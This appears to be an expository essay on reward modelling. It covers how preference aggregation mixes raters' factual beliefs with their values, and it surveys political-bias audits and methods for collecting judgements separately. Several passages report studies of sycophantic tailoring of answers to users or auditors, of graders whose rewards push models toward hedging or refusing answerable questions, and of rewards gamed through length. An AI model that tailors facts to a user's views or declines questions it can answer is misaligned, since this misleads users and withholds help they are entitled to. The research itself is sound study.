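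The calculation would be reasonable if the two raters had the crime figures backwards. It would be badly wrong if they were the only ones who had looked the figures up, because the method would then learn to reverse the votes of the two accurate raters. For empirical questions, the developer can guard against this by including some questions with known answers and measuring raters' accuracy on them. The developer has no such check for value questions, such as whether bluntness is better than tact.

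### The same vote for incompatible reasons

A unanimous vote can also mislead a developer. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away their old way of life, and the rest because they expect it to add a little convenience while leaving that way of life unchanged. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because people agree on the choice while their reasons contradict each other. He concludes that an outside body should not treat the agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

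Something similar could happen with the prompt "Should the federal minimum wage rise to $15?" Suppose one answer recommends the rise and the other recommends leaving the wage alone. Rater 1 wants people to earn more in their present jobs and thinks few jobs would be lost. Rater 2 wants low-paying firms to close so that more productive ones can replace them and thinks many jobs would be lost. The table gives each outcome's score relative to leaving the wage alone, which scores zero for both raters.

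| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that many jobs go | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Value of the rise if few jobs go | +2 | −6 | −2 |
| Value of the rise if many jobs go | −6 | +2 | −2 |
| Expected value of the rise | +1.2 | +1.2 | −2, using the averages above |

Both raters vote for the rise. Rater 1's expected value, for example, is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2. The preference data show complete agreement, so Bradley–Terry training pushes the two answers' reward scores as far apart as it can. But the raters' probabilities cannot both be right, and whichever outcome occurs, one rater will regret the rise far more than the other welcomes it. Averaging their beliefs and their values separately instead favours keeping the wage as it is.

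*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) makes the same point with two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. It then proves a theorem about how to combine people's views, assuming that everyone, including society as a whole, chooses whatever has the highest expected value by their own probabilities. The theorem replaces the usual unanimity requirement with a weaker one that applies only when everyone agrees on how likely each outcome of two options is. In that case, if everyone is indifferent between the options, society must be too.

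This weaker requirement holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities and society's values are a weighted sum of individuals' values. The two sets of weights can differ, and the theorem does not determine either one, so a developer could give more weight to the beliefs of raters with a good record on checkable questions while counting everyone's values equally. Earlier results had shown that there is no satisfactory way to combine differing beliefs and values if society must follow every unanimous preference, including the spurious ones.

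Disagreement about facts undermines a common defence of aggregating preferences in AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often justify aggregation with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under the theorem, a system that serves many people should maximise a weighted sum of what each of them values. The paper notes that the theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs. Raters who disagree about what a minimum wage does to jobs don't meet that condition.

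There is also some evidence that beliefs affect votes in practice. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which giving people different information beforehand changed both what they believed an AI agent could do and which of its behaviours they preferred. Information could change beliefs about economics less, because people often hold those more firmly than beliefs about an AI agent.

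A developer who knew raters' values could test whether an agreement was spurious. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) observe that tastes cannot be wrong, but when two beliefs are incompatible, at least one is. They therefore accept a unanimous preference only if everyone would still hold it under some shared set of beliefs. In the example, rater 1 favours the rise only if the chance of many job losses is below 25%, and rater 2 only if it is above 75%. No probability satisfies both, so their agreement fails the test. If rater 2 had merely cared less about pay than rater 1, the same two votes could easily have passed.

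Averaging beliefs has problems of its own. Mongin imagines an urn containing mostly black balls and a few white ones. Say 10% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, and an observer asks each how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Anyone who drew a white ball will say 10%, since the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10%, the average is 10%. But the observer can infer that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even.

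*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection, that Gilboa and colleagues' weaker requirement can force society to follow a shared preference that everyone would drop if they pooled their private information. Similarly, raters who have each found a different study of the minimum wage may together know more than their average estimate shows, so the developer would do better to collect the studies. For values there is usually nothing comparable to collect, so averaging or voting is more defensible.

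This separate pooling is impossible with votes alone. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that when a dataset omits who cast each vote, infinitely many populations could have produced the same vote shares. They suggest keeping several reward functions instead of one, which preserves the disagreement but does not show whether it is about beliefs or values.

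Recent work on reward models mostly treats respecting unanimous preferences as a minimum standard. Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey describes a proof that a reward model which adds up weighted features of an answer can give the lower score to an answer that every rater preferred. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the rest may mean getting a unanimous pair wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended the result to more flexible reward models, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a training method that violates unanimous preferences less often.

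Such violations are clearly faults when raters agree for the same reasons, for instance because they all recognise an invented statistic. Mongin would deny that the agreement between the two raters who want the minimum wage raised binds anyone. But if a reward model's scores went against that agreement, it would be because of how the model fitted unrelated comparisons, and the scores could just as easily go against the raters who spotted the invented statistic.

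## How trained models treat contested claims

A reward model will score any statement, including one that no rater judged and no evidence can settle. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* to test whether reward models favour one political side. They found a political tilt, which mostly remained even when they trained models only on true and false statements.

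### Matched statements from left and right

Fulay and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to write TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. They scored the statements with three publicly available reward models, which other developers had trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was widest for the largest model, but the models' training data also differed, so size may not be the reason.

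Those reward models had learned from raters, who have political preferences. To remove that influence, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models on four datasets of true and false statements. FEVER covers facts about people and things from Wikipedia, SciQ covers science, and TruthfulQA contains questions designed to draw false answers from language models. The fourth dataset had 4,000 simple statements written by AI models, some true ("orangutans are great apes") and some false ("chameleons cannot change colour"). The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on each dataset and ran each of the twelve combinations five times. Eleven of the twelve scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the larger models usually had a stronger left lean.

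A regression shows how the lean varied by topic. Its main effect is a baseline lean, and each topic's coefficient is how far that topic departs from the baseline, with negative numbers favouring the left. The lean on a topic is the sum of the two. For taxation in the public models, that is 0.641 − 0.516 = 0.125, a slight lean to the right. The standard errors are 0.182 for the coefficient and 0.139 for the main effect, so a sum this small could easily be due to chance.

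| Topic | Public models, coefficient | Public models, lean | Truth-trained models, coefficient | Truth-trained models, lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | +0.641 | +0.125 | +0.081 | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.033 | −0.483 | +0.201 | +0.151 |
| Minimum wage | −0.083 | −0.599 | +0.036 | −0.014 |
| Immigration | +0.167 | −0.349 | −0.051 | −0.101 |
| Labour unions | −0.153 | −0.669 | −0.182 | −0.232 |
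| Renewable energy | −0.344 | −0.860 | −0.061 | −0.111 |
| Climate change | −0.855 | −1.371 | −0.016 | −0.066 |

The coefficients are easy to misread on their own. The public models have a positive coefficient for immigration, yet they scored left-leaning statements about it higher. The paper's caption is misleading because it describes every topic with a positive coefficient as one where conservative statements score higher.

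Of the 15 topics in the regression, the public models leaned right only on taxation, while the truth-trained models leaned right on five, most clearly on the death penalty. The truth-trained models hardly leaned at all on the minimum wage. The results for the two sets of models may be on different scales, so the figures 0.516 and 0.050 do not establish that one set leans ten times as far as the other.

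Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lean of 0.05 gives the left-leaning statement only about a 51% chance of winning. But further training can enlarge this lean, as it enlarged the 60% majority for answer A. With a penalty of β = 0.1, a language model that started out equally likely to give either statement would end up giving the left-leaning one about 62% of the time.

### What a truth score means for a value statement

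Many of the TwinViews statements have no truth for a model to detect. One pair sets the claim that women should have the right to choose an abortion against the claim that abortion should be illegal. A reward model trained to recognise facts, such as facts about orangutans, still assigns each claim a score, which presumably depends on what the claim has in common with the true sentences in the training data. A higher score for one side therefore doesn't show that the model has detected greater accuracy.

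Only one of the nine sample pairs that Fulay and colleagues print makes outright empirical claims on both sides. Its left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and its right-leaning one is that subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste money. Even these don't contradict each other, since a subsidy could create jobs and also distort the market. The paper's average therefore combines a few testable claims with many untestable ones.

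The statements themselves may also be uneven. When Fulay and colleagues had a small language model guess each statement's politics, it gave an average probability of 81% to "liberal" for the left-leaning statements but only 65% to "conservative" for the right-leaning ones. One right-leaning sample calls for minimising investment in public transport and relying on private vehicles, which is blunter than most conservatives would put it. Two of the researchers read random samples and found no inappropriate positions, but a statement can fit its side of a debate and still be a poor version of the argument.

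Explicit political content in the truthfulness datasets would be the simplest explanation for the lean, but it is an unlikely one because Fulay and colleagues removed what they found before the training runs that produced the eleven-out-of-twelve result. They searched with keywords, checked the matches by hand, and used GPT-3.5 as a second check. About 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the other datasets had political content, including 35 SciQ items about climate change. A keyword search could still miss related material, such as the SciQ item saying that the ozone layer protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, which isn't partisan but is close to environmental politics.

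They also tested whether style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words like "not", a model could learn to give statements with those words lower scores. A simple program that looked only at runs of up to three words leaned the same way as the reward models on the AI-written facts, so style may explain the lean there. On the other three datasets, its results showed no clear relationship to the models' lean. The program could not detect broader features of style, though. Many FEVER falsehoods are oddly sweeping, such as the claim that an actress "has only ever been an author", and a reward model might learn to give sweeping statements lower scores in general.

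Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up political associations in pretraining, but they did not test this. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Compared with models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama tended to rank words about freedom and success higher and words about love and friendship lower. When they trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and a third family of models still differed even then.

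This makes it plausible that a few thousand true and false sentences would leave a model's political associations largely in place. It would also fit the finding that larger models leaned further, because they can absorb more from pretraining. But Christian and colleagues measured words about broad values, not political claims. Researchers also disagree about which way language models lean before alignment training. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research in which these models leaned right. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that the models' policy recommendations already lean left, though less than those of finished chatbots.

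The remaining possibility is that the left-leaning statements in the collection were more often accurate, in which case a good truth scorer should score them higher. Accuracy more plausibly explains the lean on climate change than on labour unions, where the truth-trained models leaned furthest left, or on the death penalty, where they leaned right. To test this explanation, researchers would have to pick out the statements that make empirical claims, have experts check them, and see whether the lean remains when both statements in a pair are equally well supported. Fulay and colleagues did not do this, and no later study seems to have either.

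### Newer audits and their categories

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with American survey respondents and found that the models' scores best matched the opinions of people from the South with less formal education. This looks very different from the result of the TwinViews test, in which three public models leaned left. UltraRM is one of those three and also one of the seven.

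The methods may explain much of this. Elle converted a model's scores for each survey option into percentages and compared them with the percentage of each group that chose it. A model that barely distinguishes between the options would produce nearly even percentages, which would match a group whose members are divided or unsure. That would fit Elle's finding that people with more extreme political ideologies were among the worst matched. A model can score a left-leaning statement slightly above a right-leaning one and still have overall scores closer to those of a group that isn't especially left-wing.

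Elle treats the survey questions as having no correct answers. That is reasonable for most of them, but one asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. Answers to that question are predictions, and some will turn out to be wrong.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can adapt to a particular user's values and preferred style. It uses user profiles built from the World Values Survey, and its example of an item that expresses a value is "Immigrants increase crime rates", though whether they do so in a given country and period is an empirical question. On an item like this, a test that scores a reward model on how well it matches the user's stance would give a higher score for agreeing with whatever the user believes about crime. A developer who trained for a higher score could teach a model to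 tell two users opposite things about the same statistics.

Without a profile to follow, the models in that study leaned towards secular values and wordy, confident answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also found that superficial features like wordiness predicted trained models' preferences much better than human ones. Across the features tested, the average correlation was +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. If these findings hold, a reward model can favor confident prose more strongly than the raters did.

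The factuality part of *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests accuracy directly. It uses ordinary answers from language models and answers from models told to slip in subtle errors, all sorted by GPT-4o into accurate and inaccurate. Reward models detected the planted errors more easily than the natural ones. They may therefore miss the error when an assistant misreports the crime trend, since that error is a natural one.

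The labels also need checking. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious items from this part of the benchmark and judged about half to be mislabeled. In some, the supposedly accurate answer had invented a fact or vaguely declined to answer. The audit picked these items because strong models disagreed with the labels, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. On a contested claim, though, a developer would want the benchmark to catch a vague refusal that an AI judge counts as accurate.

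Some developers add a fact-checker to the reward. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), a separate program checks an answer's facts with a search engine or a language model's own knowledge, and the system combines the result with an ordinary reward score. This should help with plain errors. But *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that rewards designed for factuality can end up favouring length, formatting or brevity. One looked up Wikipedia pages by title, but ordinary questions have no titles, so its factuality component contributed nothing.

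These benchmarks cover claims that an AI judge can label right or wrong, while the political audits cover statements that people disagree about for any reason. Contested empirical claims belong in both, but none of these studies reports how reward models score them separately from questions of value.

### The laboratories' own tests

Companies test their finished assistants for political bias, usually with another model as the grader. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair take opposing political positions, for example by asking for a persuasive essay in favor of each party's healthcare policy. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the model had helped both sides equally well. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% and 94% for two Anthropic models, 89%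 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Some models ran with their usual background instructions and others without, which could have affected the ranking.

Anthropic's stated aims distinguish facts from values fairly well. The company says it wants its models to be factually accurate on any topic, and to offer several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". The even-handedness score is cruder because it measures whether the evidence given for both sides is similarly strong, which a truthful assistant can't always provide on a factual question such as the crime trend.

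The grader also has to detect when a model has avoided the task. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as an alternative grader, sometimes gave good marks to a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders still agreed on 92% of the pairs they both judged, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. The models' higher agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes.

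OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that run from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and charged. A grader looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
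- refusing without a good reason

On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions made the models' answers more biased than charged conservative ones did.

Two of OpenAI's definitions of political bias make exceptions for factual questions. Disagreeing with a user about a fact doesn't count as dismissing their viewpoint, and uneven coverage is a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". To apply either rule, the grader must first classify the question as empirical or value-based, which human raters often disagree about. OpenAI doesn't report how accurately its grader does this. The company also estimates that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics,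 so the figure is weak evidence about its answers on disputed subjects.

A model that scores well on one test may score poorly on another. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave newer models matched requests about subjects such as socialism and capitalism, and looked for differences in tone, emphasis and scepticism. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistent tone and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5%. The researchers assume that a fair writer would treat the paired subjects alike. That is a good assumption for tone but a less safe one for substance, because accurate lists of two presidents' failures may differ in length.

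An assistant's answers may also depend on who it infers is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, a 2026 paper, asked six models for their own answers and for the answers they inferred the questioner wanted to hear. If models tailor their answers to the questioner, a test that asks every question in a researcher's neutral voice may not show what a partisan user would read.

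### Accurate answers that people rate as slanted

Some researchers let the public decide what counts as slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports on a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall in which more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less bias in the answers and trusted them more. Those answers also used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often.

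Most of the questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty, involved a choice between values, so the people rating the answers probably weren't mistaking plain facts for slant. They had good reason to call one answer from an Alibaba model one-sided, because it argued for abolition and left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence.

An answer can be biased even if everything in it is accurate. Suppose one assistant tells a user only that a $15 minimum wage would raise pay for 17 million workers, and another says only that it would eliminate 1.3 million jobs. Both figures come from the same official analysis, but either answer would mislead someone trying to decide whether the increase was a good idea. OpenAI says this kind of bias can appear "even when individual facts are correct".

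People might also call an answer slanted because it contradicts what they believe. A complete, well-sourced answer that violent crime fell in 2025 may look partisan to someone who is sure it rose. Hall told Harrison that the answers users see as neutral may not be the correct ones. The team planned to test questions on which the facts are clear, and Hall thought even a just-the-facts tone might strike people as biased.

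*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this could happen. The researchers asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 political issues, with separate ratings for fairness, bias, whether the answer included their own view and whether they approved of it. The ratings were strongly correlated. Stray and colleagues conclude that they all measure one thing, ideologically motivated approval, and point to similar findings about news, where people's judgements of accuracy and fairness are also correlated. A developer who asks raters about slant may therefore largely learn whether they liked the answer.

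Stray and colleagues call an answer neutral if no alternative would gain approval from one side without losing it from the other, and if it has the smallest gap in approval between the sides among all such answers. Answers with a short paragraph for each side met this standard most often. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and people liked them nearly as much as answers written for their own side.

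This is an encouraging result for value questions, and Stray and colleagues deliberately restricted their study to those. They asked whether people favour carbon taxes, for example, and not whether the climate is changing. The same rule could easily choose the wrong answer to a factual question. In this invented case, people who already believe that crime fell in 2025 and people who don't rate two answers:

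| Answer to "Did violent crime fall in 2025?" | Approval among people who think it fell | Approval among people who think it rose |
|---|---|---|
| It fell, according to police records and the victim survey | 90% | 40% |
| It depends on where you live and whom you ask | 65% | 65% |

If the groups are equally large, the two answers have the same average approval, and neither does better with both groups. The rule selects the vague answer because both groups approve of it equally. A reward model trained on ratings like these would learn that a clear answer loses approval from one group and a vague answer doesn't.

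Automated graders can create the same incentive. Phan and colleagues trained a model with a grader that scored responses highest when they fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. They report that rewarding balance alone pushes a model towards hedging and refusal, so they multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, which is low for noncommittal responses. The trained model became much more balanced in tone and more helpful. But neither score measures accuracy. If the left-leaning example said that crime had fallen and the right-leaning one said that it had risen, a response midway between them would be false.

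A grader's definition of politics can also make an accurate explanation look like evidence of bias. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) studies whether training a model on economic questions affects its politics on other subjects. Its scoring guide lists an emphasis on systemic explanations as left-leaning and an emphasis on individual responsibility as right-leaning. This fairly describes how the two sides often argue, but some events do have systemic causes and others result from individual choices. A model that explained each event correctly would therefore get a different political score depending on which events the test included.

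Ratings of slant may change even when the facts stay the same. After the presidency changed hands, Republicans became much less likely to think crime was rising, and Democrats became more likely to think so. If people rate answers by whether they agree with them, they could have rated the same accurate sentence about falling crime as left-leaning before the change and right-leaning after it. A developer who retrained on new ratings each year would then be training the model to shift its answers with election results.

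## Collecting factual and value judgements separately

Ratings can shift with politics partly because a single vote records both what a rater believes and what she likes. A developer could ask about beliefs and preferences separately, but would then have to decide whose answers to each question should count, and why. Coyne gives the clearest account of the options.

### What a rater's judgement is for

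Raters who extend the designers' judgement answer as the designers would if they had time to look at every case, so the designers can overrule them freely. Raters who supply evidence know something the designers don't, so ignoring them without a good reason would be irrational. This may be a fact about the world, such as whether a drug dose is safe, or about their community, such as whether people there would find a phrase offensive.

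When raters exercise authority, their judgements count because of whom they represent. Coyne compares these raters to a small legislature, a random or representative group whose decisions give the company a reason to act even when it disagrees with them. No single annotator has this authority, and the company has to agree to the arrangement.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
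|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who tend to agree with the designers | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' labels or with each other | One winning label is usually enough |
| Supply evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree | One winning label is usually enough |
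| Supply evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement or use the designers' labels | Keep the share of votes |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | As a representative, how would you weigh helpfulness against harm? | Don't expect agreement or use the designers' labels | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

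Agreement among raters is a weak check on contested claims, because raters who share a misconception will agree about it. Test questions with known answers work better, provided that outside experts supply the answers. If the designers supply them, the raters will again be imitating the designers.

Mixing the roles can defeat their purpose. If a company recruits a representative panel and then drops the members who disagree with its staff, the panel is no longer representative. Vague instructions can also mix the roles by accident. Coyne thinks an annotator following OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions would probably not know whether to apply company policy, her own standards or her community's. On a minimum wage question, one annotator might report what she knows about jobs, another might guess what the company wants, and a third might vote as a citizen. Coyne suspects this confusion explains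 some of the low agreement between annotators.

### Who won in 2020

Coyne also recommends roles for some sample tasks. Coyne treats the accuracy of a medication dose as a matter for evidence, and leaves the choice between an excited and a neutral tone mostly to the designers. The hard case is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but assigns this decision to public authority because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

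This recommendation combines a factual question, who won the 2020 presidential election, with a value question, whether a company's model should discuss election results at all. Joe Biden won, regardless of how a panel votes, but a panel might reasonably decide the second question. Coyne's general advice to break a rating task into parts and design a procedure for each works better here than the recommendation for this case. The developer can take the winner from the official record and ask the public about refusals. Even then, the panel should set one rule for all elections, because a model that names the winner in 2016 and 2024 but not in 2020 would cast doubt on the 2020 result.

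### Checking an answer claim by claim

An answer about jobs usually mixes factual claims with framing and advice, so a developer has to separate out the claims before anyone can check them. *FLAME* (2024) describes a method in which a program splits an answer into statements that each contain one fact, then checks each statement against retrieved evidence. The answer's score is the share of statements that the evidence supports. Answers are scored this way only if a classifier has labelled the prompt as fact-based. For other prompts, a different reward measures how well the answer follows the user's instructions.

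Sorting whole prompts is too crude for mixed questions. "Is a $15 minimum wage a good idea?" has to be classed as either an empirical or a value question, although a good answer contains both figures and a value judgement. Sorting each claim separately avoids this problem. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a language model labels each claim in an answer as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual.

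The "irrelevant" label matters because a test that only counts supported claims can reward claims that don't help answer the question. Answer B, which says that the effect on jobs depends on one's point of view, also says that some people put workers' pay first and others care more about employers' freedom. That is true, so B could score well on such a test. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports this problem with a training method that rewarded any claim supported by evidence. In 36% of the biographies the resulting model wrote, some supported claims had nothing to do with the prompt.

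The reward also has to discourage guessing. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives an answer 1 point for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed cost, ε, for every claim, correct or not. An answer that breaks certain requirements scores −1 overall. Otherwise,

reward = number of correct claims − ε × number of claims.

A correct claim therefore adds 1 − ε and a wrong one subtracts ε, so adding a claim raises the score on average whenever its chance of being correct is above ε. If ε is 0.1, a claim with a 30% chance of being true is still worth including. A developer who wants a model to state only what is at least 80% likely would have to set ε at 0.8.

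Rewarding a model for declining to answer can make it decline too often. The KnowRL method gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. On those points alone, answering scores higher on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. The released KnowRL model declined most of the questions in a test of short factual answers. A reward like this could easily teach a model to decline to answer on contested claims too.

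So far, claim-level rewards look more useful for labelling answers than for training models. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained one small model from 2024 with five methods for improving accuracy, three of which score individual claims. None of the five significantly improved results on a common set of tests, apart from two results on long answers. When the researchers rebuilt FLAME on a larger model, the accuracy gain on biographies held up, but graders preferred the model's answers to those of an ordinarily trained one only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. The rebuilt version used substitutes for some unreleased parts, which may explain part of the drop.

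### Asking whether an answer is right before asking whether it is better

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) separated accuracy from general preference by asking about accuracy first. Three annotators judged whether each of two answers to a prompt about an image was correct, then said which was better. A pair became a test of correctness if the majority found only one answer correct, and a test of preference if the majority found both correct or both wrong.

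In pilot rounds, the annotators often disagreed, so the researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions. All three then agreed on 75% of correctness judgements, up from 61%, and the rate of non-disagreement about which answer was better rose from 63% to 75%. Looking for omissions should also help with an answer like B, which gives no figures and so can't be faulted for a false one.

Raters of contested claims need an option besides "yes" and "no" for when the evidence doesn't show the answer. In one example from Yasunaga and colleagues, some annotators had questioned whether the liquid in a photograph of a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers describe such issues as "ambiguous or subjective", but what the liquid was is an empirical question that the photograph doesn't answer.

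Separate ratings may also make slightly better training data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by an AI grader, once using each answer's overall score and once using the average of its scores for different qualities. Using the separate scores raised the average benchmark result from 60.3 to 61.0 and the TruthfulQA result from 67.6 to 69.3, but the result on a test of general knowledge fell from 55.6 to 55.3.

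Coyne cites this study as confirmation that rating qualities separately works better. The gains are small, though, and the method averages the separate scores back into one, so a false answer can still score well by being charming. Ivison and colleagues tried 14 preference datasets, and the general knowledge results all stayed within about a point of each other, so this kind of preference training seems to be a poor way to teach a model facts.

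People can agree fairly well when they judge one quality at a time. For *VACS* (2026), specialists in medicine and cybersecurity and trained graduates in mathematics compared AI systems' reasoning, using a sheet that defined a single quality. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.71 for how well the reasoning would generalise to 0.86 for safety. AI models suggested 28% of the labels before people checked them, which may have raised these figures.

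*Beyond Correctness* (2025) also provides evidence that one reward model does not serve both purposes. It reports that standard reward models reach 95% accuracy on a benchmark that emphasises plain faults such as factual errors, but 52.7% on 1,800 pairs of writing samples without differences in factual errors, grammar or length, where guessing would get 50%. A developer who sees the 95% might wrongly assume that the model also predicts well what readers like.

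### Sending factual items to experts, in a fixed order

Resnick and colleagues found that crowd raters do better when they look for evidence. Some errors, however, are visible only to specialists. Yasunaga and colleagues hired experts in mathematics and 30 other subjects at $250 an hour to read answers with correct final results. The experts found flawed reasoning in about 40% of the answers, all of which a rater with only an answer key would have passed.

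Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, show how to turn separate judgements into preferences without assigning weights. Four language models responded to 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using passages that sometimes contained the answer and sometimes did not. An AI grader then labelled whether each response answered or declined, and whether it was supported by the passages, correct and complete. The first label in that order on which two responses differed decided which one won. If the passages lacked the necessary evidence, a response that declined beat one that answered.

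Training on these pairs alone only raised one model's accuracy on new pairs from 59.3% to 61.9%. Accuracy reached 81.8% after the researchers rewrote responses so that good and bad ones were similar in length, and 84.9% when they added pairs on general subjects. The total gain of 25.6 percentage points therefore came much more from balancing length than from the fixed order. Other AI graders mostly agreed with the labels, but legal experts did not check them.

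Putting support from the passages before correctness is debatable, because a response that faithfully repeats a mistaken passage then beats a correct one that the passages only partly support. This order is reasonable when the passages are an official guide to the law. For a question about saturated fat, a search might return only the trials that favour one side, so somebody would first have to make sure that the passages cover the dispute.

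### Keeping a split over values

When raters disagree about values, the developer may want to keep the disagreement instead of choosing one side. In their work on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues use several weighted reward models. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score the first answer higher should match the share of raters who prefer it.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that stresses fair pay and 40% prefer one that stresses employers' freedom. Two reward models, one favoring each answer, match this split exactly when weighted 0.6 and 0.4. A single model that only ranks the answers would put all its weight on the majority's choice, so its error would be 0.4, or 0.16 when squared.

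Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time. They train the first on the vote shares, train the next on the first one's errors, and then readjust the weights. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to match the votes better than any single ranking could, and the gains tapered off at around six. In theory, the number of models need not grow with the number of raters. If a developer could copy the preferences of *k* randomly chosen raters, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4*k*), so 25 copies would keep the typical error to about 10 percentage points.

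The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because a standard Bradley–Terry model can also express a 60% preference, as a small gap between two scores. The methods differ later, when training on that gap can make a language model give the answer that won 60% of the votes 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues would train a separate language model on each reward model, and then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights.

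Picking at random would give some users the wrong answer to a factual question. Halpern and colleagues also warn that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer, or even a refusal, is often safer than mirroring the population's views.

A developer who keeps the distribution of raters' answers has to say which people it represents. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, one in which 80% choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the overall 50–50 split perfectly. Some raters also score the same answer quite differently on different occasions, so it is worth asking them twice before treating a disagreement as one about values.

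### Plural answers above a factual floor

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) suggest that when a question has no single established correct answer, a model could present all the reasonable ones. They count an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if nearly everyone, whatever their background, would agree with it. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

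These definitions let popularity substitute for evidence. The common belief that new housing raises rents could count as reasonable, although most economists expect the opposite. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest that a model could indicate how well supported each answer is. It would be simpler to use only the evidence test for empirical questions and keep the popularity test for value questions.

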